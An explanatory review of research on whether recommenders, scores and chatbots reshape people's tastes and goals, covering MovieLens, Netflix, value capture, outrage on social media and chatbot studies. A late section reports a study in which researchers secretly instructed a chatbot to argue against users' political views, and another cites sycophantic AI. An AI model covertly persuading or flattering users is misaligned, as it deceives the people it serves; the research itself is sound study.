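For each participant, Aridor and colleagues took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down this list three films at a time, randomly assigning one film to a control group, one to a survey group and one to a recommendation group. This gave each participant three groups of 250 films, with similar predicted ratings overall.

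On days when participants visited MovieLens, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the survey and recommendation groups. Participants reported whether they had seen each film and, if not, what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. The survey left out MovieLens's predicted rating and any link to further details, so it drew attention to the films without recommending them. Participants then went to the home page, where the top row showed eight films from the recommendation group with their predicted ratings.

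The researchers invited 4,572 active users who had rated between 100 and 3,000 films, and analysed the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. The experiment ran from late March to the end of October 2021. MovieLens doesn't host films, so the researchers had to infer what people watched. Their strict measure counted a film as watched if the user gave a recent viewing date, or rated it after marking it as unseen. A looser measure counted any newly rated film.

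The table covers the sets of three in which at least one film had appeared in the survey or the top row.

| Group of films | Watched (strict measure) | Watched (any new rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The strict measure seems more reliable. The survey asked people to rate any film they had already seen, so the looser measure probably counts some films watched years earlier. By the strict measure, appearing in the survey raised a film's chance of being watched by 0.2 percentage points, and being in the recommendation group raised it by a further 1.8 points. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work mainly by giving people information about a film, not just by making them aware of it. A later version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), adds that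 this information matters most for less experienced users.

The survey is an imperfect measure of awareness, though, because people see the poster while filling in a form. In the top row, they see it when they may be looking for something to watch, and it stays there until they complete another survey. Some of the extra 1.8 points could come from this better timing and placement.

### Did recommendations change what people believed?

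People were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. Moving from the highest to the lowest level of uncertainty was associated with a 3-point rise in the chance of watching a film, about the same as a 2.7-star increase in expected rating.

But recommendations changed these beliefs very little. They had no clear average effect on uncertainty, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For the films people were most unsure about, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.017. Based on the association above, that reduction would raise viewing by only 0.05 percentage points. Expected ratings for the same films moved about 0.055 stars closer to MovieLens's prediction, which would add about 0.06 percentage points even if every change were upward. Together, these two increases are less than a tenth of the effect that Aridor and colleagues want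 to explain.

They point out that their test is conservative, because they could ask again only about films that people had still not watched. The comparison therefore left out anyone whom a recommendation had fully persuaded. This omission could hide a large change in beliefs, but most of the evidence for such a change would be missing.

Another result also does not fit easily with the emphasis on information. Recommendations changed beliefs most for films that people were unsure about, but they raised viewing most for films that people already felt sure about. The effect on viewing was about 2.5 percentage points larger for the films people were most sure about than for those they were least sure about. Here the recommendations seem to have acted more like reminders, and people may have watched a film they already expected to like once it was recommended.

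The evidence that recommendations make it easier to learn about films is stronger. Recommending a film raised the chance that someone opened its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, while showing it in the survey had no effect. People who opened the page became surer about the film, and their expected rating moved about 0.19 stars closer to the prediction. But they chose which pages to open, so the page may not have caused all of this change.

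The surveys also support the assumption behind the heist-film example. People had more similar expectations of films that resembled each other, and felt less uncertain about films close to those they had watched. This is again a correlation, since people choose what to watch. Aridor and colleagues found no sign that a recommendation by itself made people surer about similar films.

Whether the main cause was information, timing or a reminder, these results can be explained without a change in taste. But this experiment, like the German news one, would probably have missed such a change. Every participant had films in all three groups, so a new taste for westerns, for example, would have raised viewing in all three. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the recommendations narrowed anyone's viewing.

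### Netflix's frozen recommender

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at Netflix, which compared people instead of films. It covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender Netflix had at the start. The other had the normal version, which engineers kept improving, for example by retraining its models and changing the weight given to viewing time and "thumbs up" ratings. None of the updates was meant to favour titles of a particular popularity.

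The researchers called the most-played 5% of titles "superstars", the least-played 50% the "long tail" and the rest the "middle tail". The improved recommender showed people fewer superstars and more middle-tail titles, and their viewing shifted in the same direction. The long tail hardly changed.

| Outcome | Effect of the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations over titles (HHI) | −5.7% |
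| Concentration of plays over titles (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The effective number of titles, which is the inverse of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), rose by about 6% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Both figures describe users collectively and don't measure any one person's viewing.

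The experiment's closest measure of individual diversity is the number of different titles each person played. Someone who would have played 50 titles in the 60 days played 50.6 on average. Different titles also rose faster than total plays, which count each episode of a series separately, so people's viewing was slightly more varied for its volume. The average user's own mix of plays also shifted away from superstars. But neither result measures variety in the kinds of content people watched. A viewer who replaces one very popular crime drama with two less famous ones has played more titles and moved towards the middle tail, while still watching only crime dramas.

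The results count against the simple worry that every improvement to a commercial recommender pushes its users towards the same few hits. They are weaker evidence about narrowing in general, because both groups had a personalised recommender throughout and had presumably used one before. If Netflix's recommender simplifies tastes, it could have done so in both groups, and the comparison would show only the effect of two months of updates.

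### A bonus for recommended titles

Aridor and colleagues explain the Netflix results with a model in which a title's true value to a viewer never changes:

true value = general popularity + personal fit

When choosing what to watch, the viewer compares

true value + bonus if the title is recommended

with zero, which stands for doing something else. The bonus represents the recommendation's effect in reducing the effort of searching. The recommender tries to identify each viewer's best title, but when it fails, it shows a superstar, because it has more data on popular titles.

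In this invented example, the bonus is 0.4 and there are two viewers.

| | Value of the superstar | Value of the middle-tail title | Choice if the superstar is recommended | Choice if the middle-tail title is recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.5 | −0.2 | Neither | Middle-tail title |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.7 | Superstar | Middle-tail title |

When the recommender improves enough to identify the best title for both Ana and Ben, the number of plays doubles and the superstar loses its only viewer. Ana and Ben still value both titles exactly as they did before.

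Ana's case also shows why extra viewing may not make people better off. The title she watches has a true value of −0.2, so by that measure she would have been better off doing something else, unless the bonus represents a real saving of effort. The experiment's results hint at such marginal viewing. People watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter), but these titles made up a slightly smaller share of everything they started, and the share of positive ratings also fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues think people may have tried titles they would otherwise have skipped, but they couldn't tell whether the replacements for superstars were better or worse matches.

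The model fits the main results partly because it assumes that better technology helps the recommender find the right viewers for middle-tail titles more than for other titles. An appendix justifies this with a more detailed model, in which the recommender already matches superstars well and has too little data on the long tail. The assumption is plausible, but the predicted shift in recommendations towards the middle tail follows from it.

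The experiment also didn't test whether true values stay fixed. If people grow to like whatever they see, as in the models based on mere exposure, an improved recommender that shows more middle-tail titles would also shift viewing towards them. The effects on engagement were stable or grew from week to week. Gradual changes in taste could explain the growth, but so could the additional updates the improved recommender received as time passed. Sixty days may also be too short for slow changes to show.

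### What simpler recommenders would do

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used a more detailed model to estimate how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US users, who had a choice of roughly 7,000 titles. The value of a title to a user on a given day is

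(user's current weights · title's attributes) + bonus for its place on the home page + noise

The attributes are numbers learned from viewing, much as in matrix factorisation. Netflix's recommender includes some random exploration, so similar users see different titles. This helps separate the bonus from what people would have watched anyway.

To check the model, the researchers ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix made one category of title more prominent and others less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would move between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes. This is good evidence that the model can predict short-run substitution.

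They then replaced the recommendations in the model and recalculated people's choices. Engagement here means the chance that someone plays anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Engagement | Gini coefficient across titles | HHI across titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |

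Going back to matrix factorisation, the type of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier, would reduce the effective number of titles by about 27%, and showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by about 30%. The Gini coefficient hardly changes, so the claim that simpler algorithms would make consumption much less diverse depends on HHI, which gives most weight to the biggest titles. Both measures again describe all users' viewing combined.

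The fall with random titles is only 16%, even though, according to Aridor and colleagues' Netflix paper, about 80% of viewing comes from recommendations. Most people would apparently still find something to watch. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because users would trust a worse recommender less.

The study also shows why a close match between recommendations and viewing is weak evidence of influence. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people are to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on an average user, and the remaining 42% is the extra effect it has on the people Netflix targets.

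The model gives everyone the same bonus for a given title and position, so that last part doesn't mean that targeted users are more suggestible. The bonus makes more difference to someone who was already more likely to watch. If it triples the odds, for instance, a 0.1% chance becomes 0.3%, while a 5% chance becomes almost 14%.

In this model, a user's weights depend on what they have watched, whereas the simpler Netflix model assumes that tastes are fixed. Someone who watches a sports film may therefore become more likely to choose a sports series. Either the film gave them a taste for sport or it revealed one they already had. Economists have long struggled to separate the two, and Zielnicki and colleagues say doing so was not their main aim. Their simulations replace the recommendations but don't appear to let people build up different viewing histories. The 4% and 12% figures therefore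 leave out any change in taste that years with a different recommender might cause.

Everyone who wrote up the Netflix experiment worked for the company during the project. Five of the six people who wrote the structural study were employees with a financial stake in Netflix, and Aridor had been a paid contractor. Netflix benefits from the conclusion that its recommender finds people what they already want. That doesn't make the results wrong, and few outsiders could run such experiments. The MovieLens experiment has fewer such problems, since the website is non-commercial and the researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

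### Separating knowledge from taste

Suppose a recommender has led someone to watch a lot of crime dramas. If the person watched these only because they were easy to find, they should return to their old habits as soon as the home page changes. But the effect could last much longer if they have learned which crime series they like and feel safer trying similar ones, as in the heist-film example. Their choices on a neutral home page would then look much like those of someone whose tastes had changed.

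Ratings given after watching could help separate changes in taste from changes in what people know about films. Researchers could randomly assign people to different recommenders for a year, then have everyone watch and rate the same unfamiliar films. If the recommenders had changed only what people know, the groups might expect different things from the films but should enjoy them equally on average. A difference in enjoyment would be evidence that their tastes had diverged. The method is practical, since the MovieLens surveys already collect both expected and actual ratings, but persuading enough people to watch films they didn't choose would be expensive.

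Even this test has a weakness, because knowledge can affect enjoyment directly. Someone who has seen fifty crime dramas may rate the next one lower because they guess the murderer, or higher because they notice a clever variation that a newcomer would miss.

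## When scores and metrics replace richer goals

Comparing how much people enjoy the same films could reveal a change in their tastes, but not in why they watch films. Someone might start logging every film they see, enjoy watching the total rise, and by autumn be choosing short films to reach 200 before the end of the year. Their goal has become simpler, even though they may still watch as many genres as before and like the same ones.

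The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change value capture. As *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines it, a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers an explicit version of a value, typically simplified or turned into a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life.

Value capture concerns the structure of a person's goals, which the entropy of consumption does not measure. If someone divides their exercise equally among walking, running, hiking and dancing, all to raise their step count, their activities have high entropy but their goal is simple. A climber who does nothing but climb has activities with zero entropy, but may want graceful movement, a clear head and time with friends, and weigh these differently from one weekend to the next. The number of attributes and the length of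 the rule are better measures if researchers apply them to a person's reasons and not to the items they choose.

### Steps, likes and rankings

Nguyen's first example is a couple who went on a long European holiday with one of Nguyen's relatives. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily Fitbit targets. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps were more important than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about. Similarly, someone may join Twitter to meet people and come to care more about likes and followers. This can happen to organisations too, as when a newspaper pursues clicks over its own sense of what is newsworthy.

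The best-documented case is American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking them, applicants often compared the schools' missions and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder examined focused on getting into the highest-ranked school they could.

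Some applicants had a practical reason to care about rankings, since employers also care about them. Espeland and Sauder thought that most applicants cared about rankings for their own sake, but this is hard to establish from online discussions. A stronger test would offer applicants a lower-ranked school that they knew had better teaching and equally good job prospects. If some still chose the higher-ranked school, their choice would be hard to explain by incentives alone.

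Nguyen doesn't count it as value capture when people use a number as a tool and still judge whether it is worth pursuing by their richer goal. For example, someone who wants to feel better in their body might aim for a daily step count, then ask after a few months whether they are happier and move more easily. If not, they change the target or drop it.

Asking people about their values may not reveal the difference. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people's stated values stay the same, but the criteria they use to apply them change. For example, an academic still says they care about truth and understanding, but judges each of their articles by its citations.

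### Why clear numbers win

Nguyen explains why metrics leave so much out with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the area could say how much land made up a hide. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but knowing the acreage doesn't tell the official whether the land can feed a family. Large institutions need measures like the acre, which people can use without knowing much about the particular case.

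This explains why institutions use metrics, but not why individuals adopt them as goals. Nguyen gives several reasons for that:

- People tend to believe what is easy to process. Psychologists have found, for example, that a claim seems more credible in a more legible font, and numbers are very easy to process.
- Clear goals are pleasant. As in a game, people know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing.
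- Metrics make people easy to understand. Anyone can see what is good about a higher citation count, but it may be impossible to explain why climbing makes you happy and running doesn't.

The first reason seems the weakest, because the experiments are about which claims people accept as true, and Nguyen only suggests that the same effect leads people to adopt goals.

### What the person loses

Nguyen's case against value capture is compatible with people getting their values from others. Most of us get ours from parents, friends and teachers, then adapt them. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, Nguyen argues that people discover which goals suit them by living with them and noticing whether they bring interest and enjoyment or boredom and dread.

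When Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, the climbing days filled with dread. Nguyen then started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as possible, and came home rested and happy. Someone who adopts a metric exactly as they found it doesn't adjust their goal in this way, and they can't change how the metric is calculated, such as how a Fitbit counts steps. They lose the chance to adjust the goal even if they adopted the metric freely.

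The climbing story also shows a limit to the argument. Nguyen pursued a fixed external score, felt miserable and changed course. Capture does lasting harm only if people ignore such feelings or take a long time to act on them. Nguyen's career is a better example. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen describes entering philosophy to think about the meaning of life, becoming obsessed with the rankings of journals and departments, and producing papers that were boring to write. But we can't infer from a few vivid cases how often people get stuck like this, or for how long.

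Nguyen also accepts that standardised values are sometimes worth their drawbacks. Cutting carbon emissions requires millions of people to coordinate, and a shared target helps them do it. The benefit of a shared target for enjoying music is less clear.

### Ridge's defence of simplified values

In *The Value of Value Capture*, Ridge (2021) replies to an earlier book by Nguyen, a fellow philosopher. Nguyen had allowed that turning an activity into a game can be harmless when the goal is already simple, such as learning a language. Ridge argues that a simplified value can help even when the right values are complex, and that its inaccuracy can be the reason it helps.

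Ridge's example is someone with a history of binge drinking, for whom the ideal would be an occasional glass of wine. The risk that any one drink will lead to alcoholism is tiny, so each drink seems worth having, but over many occasions the risk becomes unacceptable. This person would do better to believe that they should never drink. That belief is false but doesn't make their life worse, and Ridge thinks Nguyen fails to distinguish these two ways a belief can be wrong. The app Nomo, which tracks a user's sobriety to the minute and awards chips for milestones, might help someone keep the belief.

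Small risks adding up are not enough to support the argument. Suppose a drink has a value of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a relapse, which has a value of −500. Each drink is then worth 0.5 on average. Someone who planned to have 1,000 such drinks, stopping if they relapsed, would have a 63% chance of relapsing, but the plan would still be worth about 316 on average. If a relapse had a value of −2,000, each drink would be worth −1 on average, and someone who saw the risk accurately would have reason enough to refuse it.

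Ridge also compares the drinker's successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each self does better by drinking, no matter what the others do. The comparison fits if each drink harms the later selves, for instance by making the next drink harder to refuse. But a person who considered that harm would see that the drink wasn't worth having. The false belief is useful to someone who can't be relied on to think this through at a party. Many people are like this, so Ridge's conclusion seems right, but it depends on limited self-control.

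It is less clear that the drinker's values have been captured. They adopted the rule to protect their career and family, so Nguyen could describe it as a tool that serves richer values. Ridge could answer that the rule works only if the drinker stops reconsidering it, while reflective control requires them to reconsider it. The two views might be reconciled if the drinker followed the rule without question every evening and reviewed it once a year with a doctor. The rule also simplifies only one part of their life, and may protect the complexity of the rest.

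Ridge acknowledges that false beliefs can backfire. Some evidence suggests that people who think they are one drink away from ruin may give up after a single lapse and binge. Ridge therefore suggests the milder belief that the risk of a drink is never worth taking.

### Opting out

In his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games and so deadening in institutions. Game scores are just as crude, since awarding two points per gold piece leaves out as much as a grade point average (GPA) does. In the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast about the book, *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen says the vast difference is that people can quit a game or switch to another, whereas "A student cannot opt out of GPA." 99% Invisible's *The Score* draws the same contrast between games and work, where people who abandon their targets may lose their jobs.

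Nguyen also argues in the book that scores can make values richer. The excerpt *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization* describes climbing's scoring system as necessary for discovering the joy of movement. Trying ever harder climbs in pursuit of a single measure, the grade, forced Nguyen to notice small shifts of balance, which eventually mattered more than the grade.

"Opting out" can mean leaving a scoring system or standing back from it to ask whether it matters. The Tanner Humanities Center's report of a talk, *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), combines the two when it describes value capture as losing the ability to opt out and assess what matters to you. But a person may be able to do one without the other. John and Shelley could have left at any time by taking off their Fitbits. A student who can't avoid grades may still stand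 back from them and care about them only as a way to get a job.

Nguyen makes a similar distinction in the podcast. Someone who works for money to support their family and their art is responding to an incentive, and value capture begins when they care only about the money. Capture therefore means losing the second ability, to stand back. Being unable to leave probably makes capture more likely, because the score is always there, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

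Nguyen's teaching shows how hard it can be to escape scoring systems. According to the University of Utah's *A Philosopher and Fly Fisherman’s Take on Games*, Nguyen stopped grading introductory classes so that students would learn for the love of it. Some students said they loved the class but couldn't justify attending, because they had to study for hard engineering classes that were still graded. Nguyen now has students design their own grading system.

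### Counting shapes, steps and pages

Etkin (2016), in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, tested whether counting an enjoyable activity changes how people feel about it. In six experiments, Etkin randomly assigned some people to see a running count of what they had done, with no reward or target. The table compares people who could see a count with people who couldn't. Enjoyment is on a scale from 1 to 7.

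| Activity | People | Amount done, with and without a count | Enjoyment, with and without a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring for 10 minutes | 105 | 8.7 and 6.9 shapes | 4.63 and 5.13 |
| Walking for a day | 91 | about 2,900 and 1,100 steps | 4.82 and 5.33 |
| Walking for a day, asked to look at the count | 100, in three groups | about 3,200 and 1,500 steps | 4.47 and 5.21 |
| Reading for 8 minutes | 310 | 16.1 and 13.4 pages | 5.19 and 5.97 (reading not described as work or fun) |
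| Reading for 8 minutes, online | 236 | 12.6 and 10.6 pages (no memory task) | 5.27 and 5.64 |
| Reading for 8 minutes, looking optional | 66 | 16.7 and 14.4 pages | 4.68 and 5.37 |

People who saw a count did more and enjoyed it less. The difference in enjoyment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the colouring experiment and the online one, but enjoyment was lower with a count every time. The interruption alone doesn't explain the difference. In a follow-up with 160 people, those without a count saw a random letter after each shape, and the people who saw numbers still enjoyed colouring less.

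Etkin argues that a count reduces enjoyment by making an activity feel like work. When the instructions described reading as useful and educational, the count no longer reduced enjoyment. In the third experiment, another group could choose whether to look at their step count. About 71% looked, and the group as a whole enjoyed walking as little as the people Etkin had told to look. People don't seem to expect this loss of enjoyment. When Etkin offered a step count to another 104 people, 88% wanted it, and on average they predicted that it would make walking more enjoyable.

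The step counts may be unreliable. Etkin reports them as logarithms, and converting them back shows that a visible counter more than doubled the typical number of steps. That seems too large an effect to come from just seeing the count. People whose pedometers were taped shut may have worn them less carefully, and couldn't have noticed if the devices weren't recording properly.

The colouring experiment comes closest to showing a goal becoming simpler. People with a counter used fewer colours per shape than people without one (2.5 versus 2.8), and independent judges rated their pictures as less creative. They also spent less time on each shape, about 69 seconds compared with 87. They gave up some quality to raise the count, even though a higher count earned them nothing.

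Two experiments also measured reading after the count was removed. In the online experiment, people who had seen a page count read 3.75 pages in the next two minutes, while the others read 4.20. In the last experiment, 9 of the 33 people who had been able to see a count (27%) chose to carry on reading, compared with 16 of the 33 others (48%). A standard chi-squared test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.08, not the 0.041 that Etkin reports, so the result is weaker than it appears.

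These findings only partly overlap with value capture. Etkin measured enjoyment over minutes or a day, while Nguyen is concerned with what guides people's decisions over years. Value capture also need not make people unhappy. Nguyen writes that captured people can be wholehearted and energetic, because their simplified values no longer conflict.

If people read less without the counter, the reason is also unclear. Reading may have come to feel like work, or the count may have become their reason to read. Researchers could tell these apart by offering people a choice between a book they would enjoy, with no counter, and a duller book that is faster to read, with a counter. Someone for whom reading had become work would have no reason to prefer the duller book.

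### Likes and outrage

On social media, the score comes from other people's likes and shares. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. In two experiments with 240 people in total, the researchers controlled the feedback and again found that rewarding outrage produced more of it.

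Besides responding to likes, people matched the level of outrage that was normal in their network. In more ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to feedback, presumably because they could see what was expected without waiting for likes.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports a similar pattern for posting in general. In four large online datasets, the timing of people's posts fit reward-learning models first developed for animals. In an experiment, changing the rate of social rewards changed how long people waited before posting.

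This is good evidence that social rewards change behaviour, but it doesn't show that a score has replaced subtler values. Animals also repeat what earns them rewards, presumably without ever having had such values. A campaigner who learns that angry posts reach more people may post angrily to serve the same cause as before. It would be value capture if they kept doing so for the likes after learning that it was driving supporters away.

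### The score on the screen and the choice of posts

Visible scores and algorithmic selection are separate influences. A Fitbit counts steps but doesn't recommend anything, and neither did the counters in Etkin's experiments. Someone who only watches videos on TikTok gets a feed chosen almost entirely by an algorithm but no score for watching. Value capture therefore doesn't require a recommender, and a recommender could narrow people's tastes without showing them any numbers.

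On social media, a like is both a number that the writer sees and an action that the recommender tries to predict. If outraged posts attract likes, writers may produce more of them, and the recommender may show them to more people, which brings in more likes. In Brady and colleagues' Twitter records, the feedback that users received therefore depended partly on how widely the platform had distributed their posts. Their experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the feedback themselves. Studies of overall use can't separate the effect of likes from the effect of the recommender. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, for example, found that people reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they used Twitter, which could reflect the likes, the ranking or the day's news.

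An experiment could independently vary whether like counts are visible and whether posts are ranked or listed chronologically. If hiding the counts reduced outrage equally in both kinds of feed, the visible counts would account for that reduction. If ranking increased outrage only when people could see their likes, it would be doing so by changing the counts they see. Researchers would have to assign whole communities to each version, because the reach of a person's posts depends on how other people's feeds are ranked.

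Even that experiment would measure what people post but not why they post it. To find out whether people's goals had changed, researchers could first ask them what they wanted from the platform, such as keeping up with old friends. Months later, the researchers could ask the same people to choose between a post that would please those friends and one that would get more likes from strangers.

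## Repeated conversations with chatbots

Chatbots make people's goals easier to observe in one respect, because users have to say what they want. A feed only lets people pick from what it shows, and the recommender infers the rest. A ChatGPT user can ask for a jazz record that sounds nothing like the last ten they played, and explain why if the answer is wrong. This can help people get past narrow suggestions, but only if they know what to ask for and take the trouble to ask.

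Most requests to chatbots leave out a lot. "Plan me a weekend in Lisbon" doesn't mention budget, pace or whether the person likes museums, so the assistant has to fill these in, probably with something typical. Many people also get their suggestions from the same few models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that recommenders are optimised for each user separately, while today's language models mostly learn from all users' pooled feedback. Chatbots therefore seem more likely than recommender feeds to make different people's choices alike.

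### Uniform writing and uniform wants

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models users for whom telling an AI what they want takes effort. In the model, people with common preferences accept the AI's default output because it is close enough to what they want, while people with unusual preferences explain theirs and get something closer to their taste.

Suppose three people want a birthday poem that is 1, 2 and 5 points more sarcastic than a chatbot's default, and that explaining this is as much bother as getting a poem that misses by 3 points. The first two accept the default and the third explains. Two of the three poems have the same tone, although nobody's preferences have changed. If a company trains its next model on such poems, sarcasm may become harder to get, which could lead to what the paper calls a homogenisation "death spiral". Anything that makes explaining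 easier, such as saved instructions or voice input, works against the spiral.

Researchers disagree about how uniform the models' output is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Its best-known example was that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these answers and did not find two clusters. They also objected that the original paper had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, since any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. They still found some similarity and don't claim to have settled the question, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse.

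*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that these models could erode the diversity of people's language, perspectives and reasoning. Each needs separate evidence. People's writing could become more uniform as soon as they start using an assistant, and recover as soon as they stop. If their wants had become more uniform, the similarity would persist when they wrote or chose something without help.

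### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The largest experiment on repeated exposure concerns political opinion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

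Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is within the margin of error, so the true effect could be zero.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered it, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the service after five weeks because too few people had been exposed. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

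Timing also explains part of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation right after it, while many people in the covert group had last heard an argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.17 shrank to 0.10 within three weeks. The open conversation's 21-point effect would probably have faded too.

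The result is reassuring about chatbots that wait for users to raise a subject, but it is weaker evidence about Russell's hundreds of nudges a day, because a feed can introduce a subject itself. Over eight weeks, people in the covert group had an average of two or three conversations that mentioned basic income.

People's opinions can also change without becoming simpler. The chatbot argued with both supporters and opponents, so if it had converted everyone completely, the two groups would have swapped positions and opinion would have been as varied as before. A person's position on a scale also doesn't show how complex their view is. Someone who opposed basic income only because of its cost might come to support it, but only if it replaces certain benefits and a tax on high earners pays for it. To measure complexity, the researchers would have had to vary such details and count how many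 affected each person's support.

### Preferences before and after a month of use

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured a preference more directly in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In a trial conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose to talk to a human.

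| Conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% and 43.2% | 82.6% and 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% and 34.4% | 80.5% and 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% and 19.0% | 83.1% and 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% and 31.9% | 82.1% and 76.5% |

The impersonal group is a useful baseline because its members used ChatGPT just as often but their preferences hardly changed. The groups started out surprisingly different, since chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 31.6% versus 20.2% if they were about equal in size. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, the personal and open-ended groups still moved towards AI more than the impersonal group did.

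These people's preferences shifted but did not become narrower. Adding the two percentages gives the average number of kinds of partner each person would choose, which was 1.08 both before and after the trial. In the personal group, it rose from 1.14 to 1.16. People's range would shrink if the shift continued until they would talk only to an AI, but nothing like that happened within a month.

Some of the change may also be learning. In separate experiments by the same researchers, people who spent five minutes telling a chatbot about an emotional experience came away thinking that AI was more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. They could want the same things from a listener as before but have a new opinion of who provides them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study, bears more directly on taste. If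 people find conversations with each other less satisfying, then what they enjoy has changed, not just their expectations of AI, although this would still be a change of direction.

Short-lived effects can also look like changed preferences. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 people advised strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city away from a partner. Before writing their second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values.

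Just after the conversation, people gave more weight to personal values such as achievement, relative to social values such as caring for others. Compared with the group that only read, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. If the study had ended with the second questionnaire, researchers might have concluded that chatbots make people more self-interested.

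Rahman and colleagues also tested whether people were becoming alike. They found no sign that participants' advice, or the order in which participants ranked their values, had converged, though each person's advice echoed the words and ideas of their own conversation. By the third dilemma, however, people who had talked to a chatbot differed less from one another in how sharply they separated the values they cared about from the ones they didn't. With 50 people per group, the researchers could have missed moderate convergence, and they can't tell from a single half-hour session what months of use would do.

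Longer studies are still rare. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that people's goals can change considerably over months, while most methods for training and evaluating language models assume that preferences are fixed. Shi and colleagues' trial comes closest to the kind of study needed, but it measured which partner people would choose, not how many considerations went into the choice.

### What people ask for over time

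Chat logs cover longer periods, and their results conflict. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. It divided each user's active days into quarters and counted the different kinds of task and subject in each. The counts fell by roughly 10–30% from the first quarter to the last. Users' habits hardly changed in most other ways.

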